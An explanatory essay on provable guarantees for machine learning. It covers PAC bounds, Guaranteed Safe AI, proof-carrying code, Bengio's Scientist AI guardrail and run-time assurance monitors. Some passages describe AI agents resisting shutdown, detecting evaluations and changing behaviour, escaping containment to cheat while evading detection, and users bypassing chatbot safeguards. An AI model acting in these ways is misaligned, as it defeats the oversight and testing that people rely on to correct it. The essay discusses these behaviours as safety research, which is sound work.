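# Strong guarantees for machine learning as a research priority for near-term reliability and long-term safety

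## What the 2015 priority says and what a guarantee is

A guarantee for a machine learning system is a proved statement that, if stated assumptions hold, the system meets a stated requirement, either always or with a stated probability. To build such a system, an engineer chooses a general form of program with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure sets those numbers so that the program does well on a collection of examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, so people can't check them by reading, and most of what they know about the system comes from trying it out. A guarantee is useful because it also covers cases that nobody has tried, and because its conditions are explicit.

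Guarantees entered the discussion of AI safety as one of many topics in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015). The paper proposes research for both systems already in use and systems that might one day surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Daniel Dewey worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, is president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds research on the risks of powerful technologies.

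Over 8,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter of the same title, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis. The letter recommends research on making AI robust and beneficial, attaches the list as a set of examples, and does not use the word "guarantee". The signatures are therefore evidence of wide support for the general aim, but very little evidence of support for this item.

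### The claim

The item stands in the long-term half of the article, under the heading "Validity". It runs to a single paragraph, which comes apart into four claims:

1. Strong guarantees for machine learning methods matter for present systems.
2. They will also matter for the safety of much more capable ones.
3. The work will have most long-term value if it aims at the kinds of unexpected generalisation that would be worst in very general and capable systems.
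4. If systems could learn some concepts reliably, people might use those concepts to define tasks and constraints for such systems.

Generalisation is how a trained system handles inputs that were not among its training examples. Russell and colleagues care most about how a system's learned version of a high-level human concept carries over, or fails to carry over, into "radically new contexts". For example, a system might learn to recognise injury from hospital records and accident reports. Even if its notion of injury matches ours on every record, we can't tell from the records whether it will still match when the system is weighing a plan that no human has ever carried out.

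The fourth claim is about why such a concept would be useful. Designers now have to state a goal in terms that a machine can already compute, such as a score in a game or a count of items sorted. If a machine had learned a reliable concept of injury, a designer could set a task and add "without injuring anyone", and the machine would use that concept to interpret the phrase. This reliability is hard to achieve because a capable planner searches through many possible actions, including some quite unlike anything in its training data, and the concept has to hold up for those too. The fourth claim therefore depends on success with the third. Russell and colleagues hedge it, saying it "might be possible", and add that little work existed on the topic.

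The article argues for concern about later systems because the same kind of failure does more harm as systems gain power and autonomy. A modest investment in research makes sense even if such systems are unlikely, as long as their probability is not negligible, just as people insure their homes against fires they do not expect. This argument does not show that a system should stay out of use until somebody has proved it safe, and the article never draws that conclusion. Its introduction describes robust AI as AI whose "benefits are guaranteed", which sounds like a demand, but the section on verification says only that safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars should be verifiable "when possible". The article does not settle how much weight guarantees deserve.

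### A cross-reference that leads nowhere

Russell and colleagues divide the ways a system can fail to do what its makers want into four areas. Verification means showing that a system meets its formal requirements ("Did I build the system right?"). Validity concerns whether a system that meets those requirements also avoids unwanted behaviour ("Did I build the right system?"). Security deals with manipulation by outsiders, and control deals with human authority over a system already running.

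The paragraph on guarantees describes them as an area that the authors had already highlighted for short-term *validity* research. But the short-term validity section discusses a robot vacuum cleaner and ethics, not guarantees for learning. The discussion of what theory can prove about learning algorithms is in the preceding section, on short-term *verification*.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's draft of 23 January 2015, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, already has the same cross-reference and the same gap. Its verification section also has a sentence, absent from the published article, that calls for methods of "making strong statements about the performance of machine learning algorithms". That sentence is the closest the draft comes to the highlighting that the later paragraph refers to.

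The article's paragraph also appears, nearly word for word, in *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a longer companion document that the Future of Life Institute offered to grant applicants as its fullest list of questions. In the survey, the paragraph's subject is "Reliable generalization of concepts" instead of "Strong guarantees for machine learning methods". The survey also repeats the claim about short-term validity research, which is no more accurate there than in the article.

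This is probably an editing slip, but the two phrases name different things. Even an excellent proven limit on a model's error for data like its training data may reveal nothing about how its concepts behave in a new setting, while experiments can show that a concept carries over well without proving anything. The survey's phrase fits the rest of the paragraph better, since everything after the opening sentence is about concepts in new contexts. The article's phrase sets a higher bar because it requires proof. Combining them would mean proving results about generalisation to unfamiliar conditions, which is the hardest version of the request.

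### The form of a guarantee

Russell and colleagues give the general form of a verification theorem: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Everything proved about learning systems has this form, so it is useful to ask what φ and ψ are in any proposed guarantee.

This form of guarantee works best for ordinary software. The article's example is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that manages a computer's memory and processes) that its developers checked mathematically against a formal specification. Here φ describes the machine that runs the code, which engineers understand well because other engineers designed it. A robot's φ has to describe streets, weather and people. Russell and colleagues mention one way around this problem, which is to prove only that the system acts correctly given the knowledge it has. This is often the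 practical choice, but the theorem then helps only as far as that knowledge is right.

Even if a theorem of this form is correct, the system can still disappoint. This can happen because φ is false in the real world, so the theorem guarantees nothing about ψ, or because the system satisfies ψ but people dislike the result. The article's example of the second problem, from Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, is a robot vacuum cleaner required to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot can also empty its dirt container, so it dumps the dirt on the floor, cleans it up, and repeats this until its battery runs out. The proof is correct, but the designers should have required a clean floor instead.

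The two failures can also combine. Suppose the designers correct the requirement to "the floor is clean" and prove that the robot meets it, assuming that anything on the floor is dirt. If somebody drops an earring, the robot will clean the floor, as proved, but it will remove the earring too. The requirement does harm here only because the assumption is false.

Russell and colleagues say one cannot prove that ψ is the right requirement, because such a proof would need a formal definition of "beneficial" or "desirable" to compare ψ with, and nobody has one. They add that, in software verification, writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code, a difficulty that grows as tasks get broader.

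In these terms, the 2015 paragraph looks less misplaced. A theorem about learning is a form of verification, with its own φ and ψ. It also bears on validity in two ways. Unexpected generalisation happens when φ, the assumption that new data resemble old data, turns out to be false. And a reliably learned concept could be used to write a better ψ.

### Probably approximately correct

Most proved statements about learning are probabilistic. Learning theorists call them ε-δ or "probably approximately correct" guarantees. They state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, some quantity of interest is within ε of the desired value. Here ε is the tolerated error, and δ is the maximum probability that the error exceeds ε.

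The simplest case needs no learning at all. Take a classifier, say a program that labels photographs, whose training is over and whose numbers no longer change. Draw n fresh photographs independently from one fixed distribution (statisticians write "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed) and count the mistakes. Write p for the true error, meaning the probability of a mistake on a new photograph from the same distribution, and p̂ for the measured error, the share of mistakes in the test. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far apart the two can be:

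P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is √(ln 40 / 20,000), or about 0.0136. A classifier that gets 5% of the test photographs wrong therefore has a true error between about 3.6% and 6.4%, with 95% confidence. The calculation uses no information about how the classifier works, so it applies equally to a neural network with billions of parameters and a list of hand-written rules.

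Cutting δ from one in twenty to one in a million greatly increases confidence but only widens the margin from 1.4 points to 2.7. Narrowing the margin requires much more data, because ε is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so a margin ten times narrower takes a hundred times as many photographs.

The 95% is the probability, over random choices of the test set, that the bound holds. It is not the chance that the next photograph gets the right label, and the guarantee does not apply if the next photograph comes from a different distribution. In the notation of the last section, φ is "all examples, in the test and in use, are independent draws from one distribution", and ψ is "the true error lies within 1.4 points of the measured one". The theorem does not address whether 5% is good enough or whether the labels are the right ones to want.

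### On average, on every input, over a whole course of action

The Hoeffding guarantee limits how often a classifier is wrong on average over the distribution, but not where its mistakes fall. A classifier with a true error of 1% can be wrong about every photograph of some rare kind, if that kind makes up less than 1% of the total. Mistakes can also lie very close to inputs that the classifier handles well. Fuxin Li, who won one of the grants that followed the 2015 letter, wrote that changes to an image too small for a human eye to notice significantly raised the error rates of image-recognition networks. His project summary is in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Such altered images rarely appear in a random sample, so a test on i.i.d. data can miss them completely.

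A guarantee **on every input** rules this out for a stated set of inputs. The seL4 proof is of this type. It involves no probability, and one counterexample would refute it. However, ψ must be a property that can be checked mathematically for each input. "The label is correct" doesn't qualify for photographs, because nobody has a formula for whether a picture shows a cat. "The label stays the same when no pixel changes by more than a set amount" does qualify, but it is a much weaker property, since a classifier that labels every picture a cat satisfies it.

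Systems that act need a guarantee **over a whole course of action**, because their safety rarely depends on a single decision. Suppose a controller makes a dangerous mistake once in a thousand decisions, and a day's work takes a thousand decisions. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in a day is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If they are not independent, the only safe calculation is to add the thousand probabilities, which gives an upper bound of 100% and so rules out nothing. To keep that bound to at most 1% for the whole day, the rate per decision has to fall to one in 100,000. A system's actions also affect the situations it encounters next. A car that drifts toward the kerb encounters views of the road that careful drivers never recorded, so its own mistake takes it outside the data used to estimate its error rate.

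People have obtained guarantees of this kind for some physical systems. André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University built KeYmaera, a tool for proving properties of systems that combine computer decisions with physical motion. According to his project summary in the Future of Life Institute's announcement, it was used in a safety analysis of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, though this took what he called "non-negligible effort". Engineers can write down the equations of motion for aircraft, which helps a great deal.

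People often mistake one kind of guarantee for another. For example, "proved 99% accurate" describes an average over cases like those in the test, though it sounds like a statement about the case in front of you.

### The verdict of 2015

Russell and colleagues wrote that statistical learning theory gave ε-δ bounds mostly for "somewhat unrealistic settings", and that even there the bounds needed "prohibitively large sample sizes" to be meaningful. The two settings they named were supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) with i.i.d. data, and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a reward) with one agent, a simple design and full observability, which means the agent can see everything about its surroundings that matters to its choice.

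At first this is puzzling. Ten thousand photographs is not a prohibitive number, and the Hoeffding margin was respectable. The difference is that the classifier in that example was fixed before anyone drew the test set. A learning algorithm looks at the data first and then picks, from all the classifiers it could have produced, one that happens to do well on them. To trust its measured error on those same data, one needs the margin to hold for all the candidates at once. The crudest way to get this is to add up the failure probabilities of N candidates, which turns the formula into

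ε = √( ln(2N/δ) / 2n )

For a million candidates and 10,000 examples, the margin is about 3 points, which is still useful. For a modest program with a million yes-or-no settings, N is 2 to the power of a million and the margin is 589 percentage points, which is true of any classifier. Getting back to 1.4 points would take about 1.9 billion labelled examples. Theorists have sharper tools than this calculation and have been searching ever since for informative bounds on large trained networks, but the calculation shows why the samples needed can be "prohibitively large".

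Keeping 10,000 examples aside, training on the rest, and applying the simple formula at the end avoids the problem for a classifier that never changes after its test. This is the easiest valid guarantee to obtain in machine learning, but it does not show beforehand whether training will succeed. It also does not cover a system that keeps learning in use, since that system is no longer the one that was tested. The complaint about unrealistic settings still applies, because more data from one distribution narrows ε but does not ensure that the data the system receives in use will follow that distribution.

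The 2015 documents also raise doubts about formal verification that have held up well. The article warns that, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot establish in the obvious way that a similar formal system is accurate. This is a problem for verifying systems that modify or improve themselves, and the article says it was not known whether researchers could get around it. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* grants that good software engineering standards might give more confidence in large AI systems than formal verification. It adds that even if verification is best in the long run, it might be too expensive for whichever teams are closest to building a very capable system.

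### What the money went to

After the open letter, Elon Musk pledged $10 million, and the Future of Life Institute ran a competition for the money. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) listed verification and validity among the eligible topics and gave priority to work on much more capable systems, or on near-term problems whose solutions would be first steps toward long-term ones. This rule applied the reasoning of the 2015 paragraph to funding. The institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, contributed $1,186,000, and Dewey helped to administer the competition.

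No category of the competition bore the name "strong guarantees", but several projects belong there. Percy Liang of Stanford came closest to the wording. The institute recommended $255,160 for his project, *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness*, which proposed learning algorithms with "strong static and dynamic guarantees". Liang's complaint was that existing methods assume that conditions in use resemble those in training, and that they fail without any warning when this is false. His remedy had a part for each half of the complaint. Instead of training a model for one distribution, he would train it to do as well as possible on the worst member of a whole family of distributions, which amounts to proving the theorem under a weaker φ. The system would also test during operation whether even that weaker φ still held, and switch to a reasonable fallback when it did not. (A further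 strand dealt with learning the hidden process behind the data, beyond its visible outputs.)

Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, then president of the main American association for AI research, was recommended for $200,000 in funding for *Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence Via Anomaly Detection and Explanation*. He wanted systems to act cautiously in the face of "unknown unknowns", features of the world that their designers had not modelled at all. For supervised learning, he planned to start from conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of possible answers with a proved probability of containing the right one. He would then add a detector for inputs unlike any seen before. His reinforcement learning systems would ensure that they avoided unsafe outcomes before pursuing their objective.

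Other winners proposed guarantees for a system's reasoning. According to the Future of Life Institute's project summaries, Stefano Ermon proposed methods of probabilistic reasoning that come with certificates of their accuracy, and Alex Aiken proposed generating programs for such reasoning together with formal proofs that they obey the laws of probability. Both projects would help a system reason correctly from its model of the world, but they would not make that model accurate.

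The same round also funded a project that rejected the approach. In a summary on the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page, the Swiss laboratory IDSIA argued that proofs about self-improving machines prove very little because they rest on idealised assumptions that describe the real world inaccurately and incompletely. It proposed letting such machines make small, reversible changes to themselves and keep only those supported by experience.

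## The case for requiring guarantees of the whole system

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to justify high confidence that an AI system is safe, with evidence that is at least partly quantitative. Russell and Tegmark, who had made the much milder 2015 claim, are co-authors. So are Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, and David Dalrymple, who led Safeguarded AI, a British government research programme.

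The guarantee would cover the AI together with the hardware and software around it, and would concern the effects of the system's actions on the world. A proof that small changes to a picture never alter a classifier's label would not be enough.

### From irreversible failures to a burden of proof

The case has five steps, and some of them depend on how capable the system is.

Some failures cannot be undone. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, point out that an AI agent with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. If it were better than people at planning, hacking and persuasion, it might succeed, and nobody could then correct it. Engineers usually learn from accidents, but they couldn't apply the lessons of one that ended their control. Bengio and colleagues don't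 claim to know how likely this is. They appeal to the precautionary principle, under which people should assess a risk before taking it if the harm could be extreme and its probability is unknown. This argument applies mainly to systems far more capable than today's, although a simple program in charge of a dam could also do permanent damage.

Tests miss rare failures in every current product. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which went through several months of detailed evaluation, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Rarer failures take more trials to find. Many users are also looking for failures, and some may be better at it than the testers.

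A test is also informative only if the system behaves in the test as it will in use. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues suggested that a system might recognise a test environment and subvert the evaluation. There is now some evidence of this. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models detected that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. Bengio's September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks while trying to evade detection. So present systems already have this problem to some degree, but it would be much more serious in a system that could behave well through months of testing and then stop.

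Strong optimisation tends to find the cases where a model is wrong. Suppose a learned safety check is wrong about one plan in a million. Nobody would notice on a random sample of plans. But a planner that searches ten million plans will find about ten of these errors, and if breaking the rules raises a plan's score, one of those ten may score highest. Bengio and colleagues call such finds "false treasures" because they exist only in the model. Current systems already have this problem, and it gets worse with capability because a stronger planner searches more widely.

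Finally, other dangerous industries have to meet strict safety standards. Dalrymple and colleagues mention aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices, and propose that society limit how often harm of each size may occur per year. They also say that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, compare their proposal to drug approval, where a company must prove to a regulator that a drug is safe before selling it.

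These precedents support making the developer responsible for showing safety and stating the acceptable risk as a number. They don't go as far as requiring mathematical proof, since drug companies show safety through clinical trials, which are tests on samples of people. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for such evidence when they ask for a quantified case from "either or both empirical and theoretical arguments". But they add that any test relies on strong assumptions about the conditions of use, and they conclude that more capable systems will need an explicit model of the world.

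The argument depends mostly on its first step. If a failure is recoverable, a developer can release a product, monitor it and repair it, and the other four steps are reasons to do this more carefully. They become reasons to withhold the product only if the first serious failure might be unrecoverable.

### Proofs that nobody has to take on trust

Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, made the most demanding version of the proposal in 2023. It relies on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. A program of about 300 lines can check any proof written in Metamath, a formal language for mathematics. People could therefore let a powerful AI search for a safety proof without trusting it, because a correct checker would reject any false proof.

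In their plan, AI first discovers how to do a task, then writes the method as ordinary code, together with a proof that the code meets a specification. People remain responsible for the specification. George Necula proposed this idea, called proof-carrying code, in 1998. Hardware checks the proof using a checker that the AI is not allowed to write, and runs only code whose proof passes.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the final programs will generally not be neural networks, because a network's workings look too messy to verify. Networks would do the learning, and what they learned would then have to be converted into code. The AI could write down what it knows, though Tegmark and Omohundro concede that this might require human-level AI, which may arrive too late to help. Alternatively, a second AI could examine the trained network and extract its algorithm, which would extend work in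 mechanistic interpretability.

The same checks would apply to physical machines. If a terrorist group tried to use AI to make and spread a virus, the software would not design the virus without a proof that it was harmless, the DNA synthesiser would not make it, and the drones meant to spread it would not take off. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then move on to the chips that run advanced AI and the factories that make them.

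"Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI" argues that provable safety is the only way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI). The argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Because computers have finitely many states, the paper reasons, a safety property without a proof can be violated, and a hostile AI may find out how.

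If a finite machine is completely described, any true property of it can in principle be proved by checking every state. But a machine with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ states, so a true property might have only proofs that are too long for anyone to find. Failing to find a proof is therefore weak evidence of a flaw. A proof also applies only to the machine as described. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, note that attackers have compromised formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware.

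Tegmark and Omohundro have a better argument that doesn't rely on Gödel. Even if some system were safe without a proof, people would have to rely on beliefs and evidence when deciding whether to use it, and a clever adversary can manipulate both.

### World model, specification and verifier

The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, which they call Guaranteed Safe AI, accepts a wider range of guarantees and does not require anybody to understand the AI itself. It has three parts:

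- A **world model** m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next.
- A **specification** ψ gives each pair of policy π (the system's rule for choosing actions) and world model m a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt.
- A **verifier** computes ψ(π, m), or finds limits for it.

The system qualifies if the verifier's result falls within a range that society permits. In the earlier notation, the world model supplies the assumptions φ.

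The model returns a set of distributions because people often don't know the right probabilities. Human behaviour is the main example. The model can list everything an operator might do instead of predicting what they will do, and the verifier must then show that the system is safe in every case.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

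| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people can test against models from science | Rules in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
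| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics | A logical formula in which neural networks stand for some human concepts | An automated search for failures that sees only inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None; the requirement must hold in every possible world | AI-written rules made of parts that people have audited | The same search, with access to internal states |
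| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

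A chatbot that follows written rules and has passed tests by automated attackers would be at about level 0 for its world model, 2 for its specification and 4 for its verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Their definition is looser than this because it also allows estimates that become correct only as computing power grows without limit. Such an estimate may be useful, but it doesn't bound the harm a system can do when it is first switched on.

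Level 5 for world models, where a guarantee must hold in every possible world, suits requirements that concern only the system's own output, such as "never send a command above this voltage." A requirement like "never cause a blackout" can't be guaranteed this way, because blackouts also depend on storms.

Russell's phrase "provably beneficial" concerns the specification. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a machine play a game with the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward is. The machine has to learn it from the person's behaviour and feedback, so it has an incentive to take both into account. The theorem to prove would be that the machine benefits the person. Because the machine treats the requirement as unknown, this partly answers the 2015 point that nobody can prove a written requirement is the right one. But φ must now include an assumption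 about how people's behaviour reflects what they want.

### A limit on blackouts

Dalrymple and colleagues name power grids as a promising use but do not work one through. The figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose an AI controls a regional power grid, deciding which generators run and which lines carry the load. The regulator requires that the probability of a blackout affecting more than a million people be at most 1 in 1,000 per year. That limit alone would allow the controller to cut off 900,000 people every evening, so the regulator adds limits for smaller blackouts. This is why Dalrymple and colleagues want a limit for each size of harm. The specification is at level 3, since a blackout is easy to define formally.

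The world model mixes levels, as the framework permits. The model of current flowing through lines uses known physics and might reach level 4. Experts can audit the models of demand and weather, which puts those at level 3. If engineers know only that lightning disables a certain line between two and five times a year, the world model includes every rate in that range. It also allows for operators responding to an alarm at once, late or never.

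Suppose a level 9 verifier then proves that, for every combination the model allows, the probability of a major blackout is at most 0.0004 per year. That is well within the limit of 0.001, but the proof covers only the model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in the world for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The limit leaves 0.0006 for errors in the model over a year of 8,760 hourly steps, so ε can be at most about 7 in 100 million. The model can therefore be wrong at most about once in 1,700 years, and no electricity company has records that could establish this.

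The calculation counts every modelling error as a blackout, which is too pessimistic. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend checking during operation for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and handing control to a simpler, trustworthy backup when they appear. The backup is needed because simply switching off a grid controller would cause a blackout. If the monitor and backup handle 99% of errors safely, the model can be allowed to be wrong about once in 17 years, a much more reasonable requirement, though the 99% figure would need its own evidence. They also suggest verifying a system for a limited period and renewing the approval only if it passes again, which would let a model for the next day use that day's weather forecast.

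### When, and at what price

Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that their approach would "soon" be technically feasible, because AI was getting better at proving theorems and interpreting networks. On cost, they asked whether survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion, and compared those sums with the world's annual output of $105 trillion. The sums are amounts people might be willing to pay, not estimates of what the work would cost.

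Dalrymple and colleagues are more cautious. They say that proving even fairly simple properties of software takes a lot of specialised labour, and that AI might be able to do most of it "in the coming years". They expect much of the expense to come at the start, because later systems could reuse the same specifications and proof methods, whereas developers have to repeat a full set of tests for each new system. They also list smaller projects that would be valuable even if the larger plan fails, such as computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in permitted places.

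The joint paper does not repeat the earlier claim that proof is the only path. Dalrymple and colleagues say their framework "may not be the only route" to quantitative guarantees, and they recommend a portfolio that includes ordinary testing. Tegmark and Omohundro are co-authors, but a paper with seventeen authors is not good evidence that any one of them has changed his mind.

### An AI without goals

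Bengio proposes making the guarantee easier to get by building a less dangerous kind of system, called Scientist AI. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues say that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals, and means of acting on the world. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it would have no goals, and its only action would be to report probabilities.

One part of the system proposes theories of cause and effect and weighs them by how well they explain the data and how simple they are. The other part answers questions by combining the theories' predictions. If one of two well-supported theories implies that a switching operation will overload a power line, the answer reflects that risk. A system that relied only on the single best theory might miss it.

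Such a predictor could act as a guardrail for other AI systems. Given a safety rule and a proposed action, it would estimate the probability that the action violates at least one plausible reading of the rule, and block the action if that probability is too high. Bengio and colleagues say that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks. They would adapt an existing language model in the short term, but plan eventually to train a predictor from scratch so that it never learns to imitate or please people.

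The safety guarantee in 2025 was asymptotic, meaning that the predictor's answers would approach the correct probabilities given its data and starting assumptions as computing power increased. Dalrymple and colleagues generally place this way of building a world model at level 2.

Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. LawZero began with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* In January 2026, Fortune quoted Bengio as "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues published the formal argument in a paper in July 2026.

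It depends on two design rules. The first is to record most human text as "someone claimed X" instead of "X", so that the predictor explains what people say without adopting it. The second is that training must never reward the predictor for what happens in the world as a result of its answers. The theorem then limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause a specified harm too often even behind its guardrail:

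P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

All possible predictors can be grouped into bands, each containing predictors with about the same training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, when predictors are drawn at random as they would be before training. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion, the bound would be 100%, which guarantees nothing.

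The inequality is simple algebra, so the argument depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many false reports of safety that fit together, and random errors rarely do. They argue that C is small because nothing in the training favours dangerous predictors. Both are plausible arguments rather than measurements. The paper also gives requirements, but no finished method, for the step that rewrites human text.

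The theorem does not cover deliberate misuse, unintentional errors caused by too little data or computing power, manipulated questions, or interactions among several predictors. It also measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would expect from the available data, so it does not cover hazards that the data do not reveal. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case resting on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee", and proposes experiments to test those assumptions.

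Bengio has also changed his position on agents. In 2025, the main attraction of Scientist AI was that it would not be an agent. By April 2026, when the podcast host Rob Wiblin interviewed him, he believed that the same predictor could become a capable agent and keep its safety guarantees. The July paper does not establish this, because it does not cover the safety of agents built on the predictor. LawZero says it is now working on such agents.

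Critics whom Wiblin mentions doubt that the method would be so sound in practice, and think it may come too late, because the most advanced systems are improving fast and are very expensive to match. A guardrail that has to be as capable as the system it guards is especially at risk of coming too late. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the Canadian and German governments are now giving LawZero CA$300 million for researchers, computing power and a Berlin office. According to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*, Canada's share is CA$150 million and Germany's is €100 million. CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers* reports that Bengio also wants to slow the competition by having companies and governments stop developing ever more capable AI.

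## The case for guaranteeing parts of a system

Unlike Bengio's guardrail, some safeguards can be much simpler than the AI they check. A program that keeps a drone inside a fence needs the drone's position, speed and braking limit, but it doesn't need to be able to plan a route. People who favour this approach would pursue proofs for the parts of a system whose requirements they can state exactly, and rely on other evidence for the rest. The parts with proofs might be the ordinary software around a learned model, a small learned component with one narrow job, or a simple controller that takes over in an emergency.

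*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015) suggests building AI systems from separate modules, such as one that predicts, one that estimates the current state of the world and one that chooses actions. Engineers could then prove something about each module and combine the guarantees "according to their connections". According to the article, nobody yet had the formal "algebra" needed to define and compare such designs. Its long-term half claims only that even very large systems could have some safety guarantees if theorists understood how to extend proofs from components to entire systems. As evidence that verification had advanced, it cites the seL4 kernel and HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

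### How verified software stood up to attack

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports how much work both projects took and what they achieved. The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof has about 480,000. Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, proving it correct took another eleven, and the team spent nine more improving its proof tools. In the standard speed test, the kernel was about 10% slower than an unverified competitor.

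HACMS applied such methods to vehicles and paid professional hackers to attack the results. At the start, the hackers could take over a commercial quadcopter in flight and lock out its operator. The researchers then rewrote most of its software and proved, among other things, that the new version would discard any message without valid credentials. The hackers had six weeks, the complete source code and all the design documents, but they could not break in.

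The next test is closer to the problem of AI. Engineers can rarely replace all the software on a vehicle, so the researchers used seL4 to divide one computer into two partitions. The first held the verified, security-critical code, and the second held Linux and an unverified camera application. The hackers received full administrator rights over the second partition. They destroyed the camera application while the quadcopter was flying, but they could not leave their partition or disturb the flight. They also failed to do so on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. A learned model could replace the camera application without changing the proof about the partitions.

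Fisher ran the programme, so this account is not independent, and six weeks of failed attacks do not prove that the system is secure. The researchers also assumed that the hardware was correct and ruled out physical attacks. But independent evidence suggests that verified software tends to fail where its assumptions fail. John Regehr, who studies programming languages, tested a range of C compilers with random programs and found 325 bugs. The few he found in CompCert, a verified compiler, were in an unverified part and in the description of the hardware. After six years of processor time, he had found no errors in the verified middle of CompCert, although every other compiler he tested had errors in the corresponding part.

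### A checker that can overrule the controller

Verified software can also supervise a learned controller that nobody can verify. Engineers call this run-time assurance. They begin by defining a safe set S of states, such as "inside the fence". Then they write a backup controller simple enough to prove things about, and find a smaller set R within S. From any state in R, the backup must be able to keep the system in R for ever, whatever disturbances the model allows. Each decision then goes as follows:

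1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. A verified monitor works out every state that the action could lead to before the next decision.
3. If all those states are in R, the system carries out the action.
4. If any of them is outside R, the monitor discards the action and the backup takes over.

The proof is a short induction. Suppose the system is in R now. If the monitor accepts the action, the next state is in R because the monitor checked it. If the monitor rejects the action, the next state is in R because the backup keeps it there. A system that starts in R therefore never leaves R, and so never leaves S. The proof requires no assumptions about the learned controller, so it holds even if the controller is faulty or adversarial.

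Finding R is the difficult part. In an invented example, a drone is flying towards a fence at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs v²/2a, or 10 metres, to stop. Its learned controller proposes accelerating at 5 metres per second squared for the tenth of a second until the next decision. That would bring the drone about 1 metre closer and raise its speed to 10.5 metres per second, from which it needs about 11 metres to stop. The monitor must reject the action unless the fence is at least 12.05 metres away. A monitor that only checked whether the drone would still be inside the fence at the next decision would accept the action 2 metres from the fence, where no controller could prevent a crossing.

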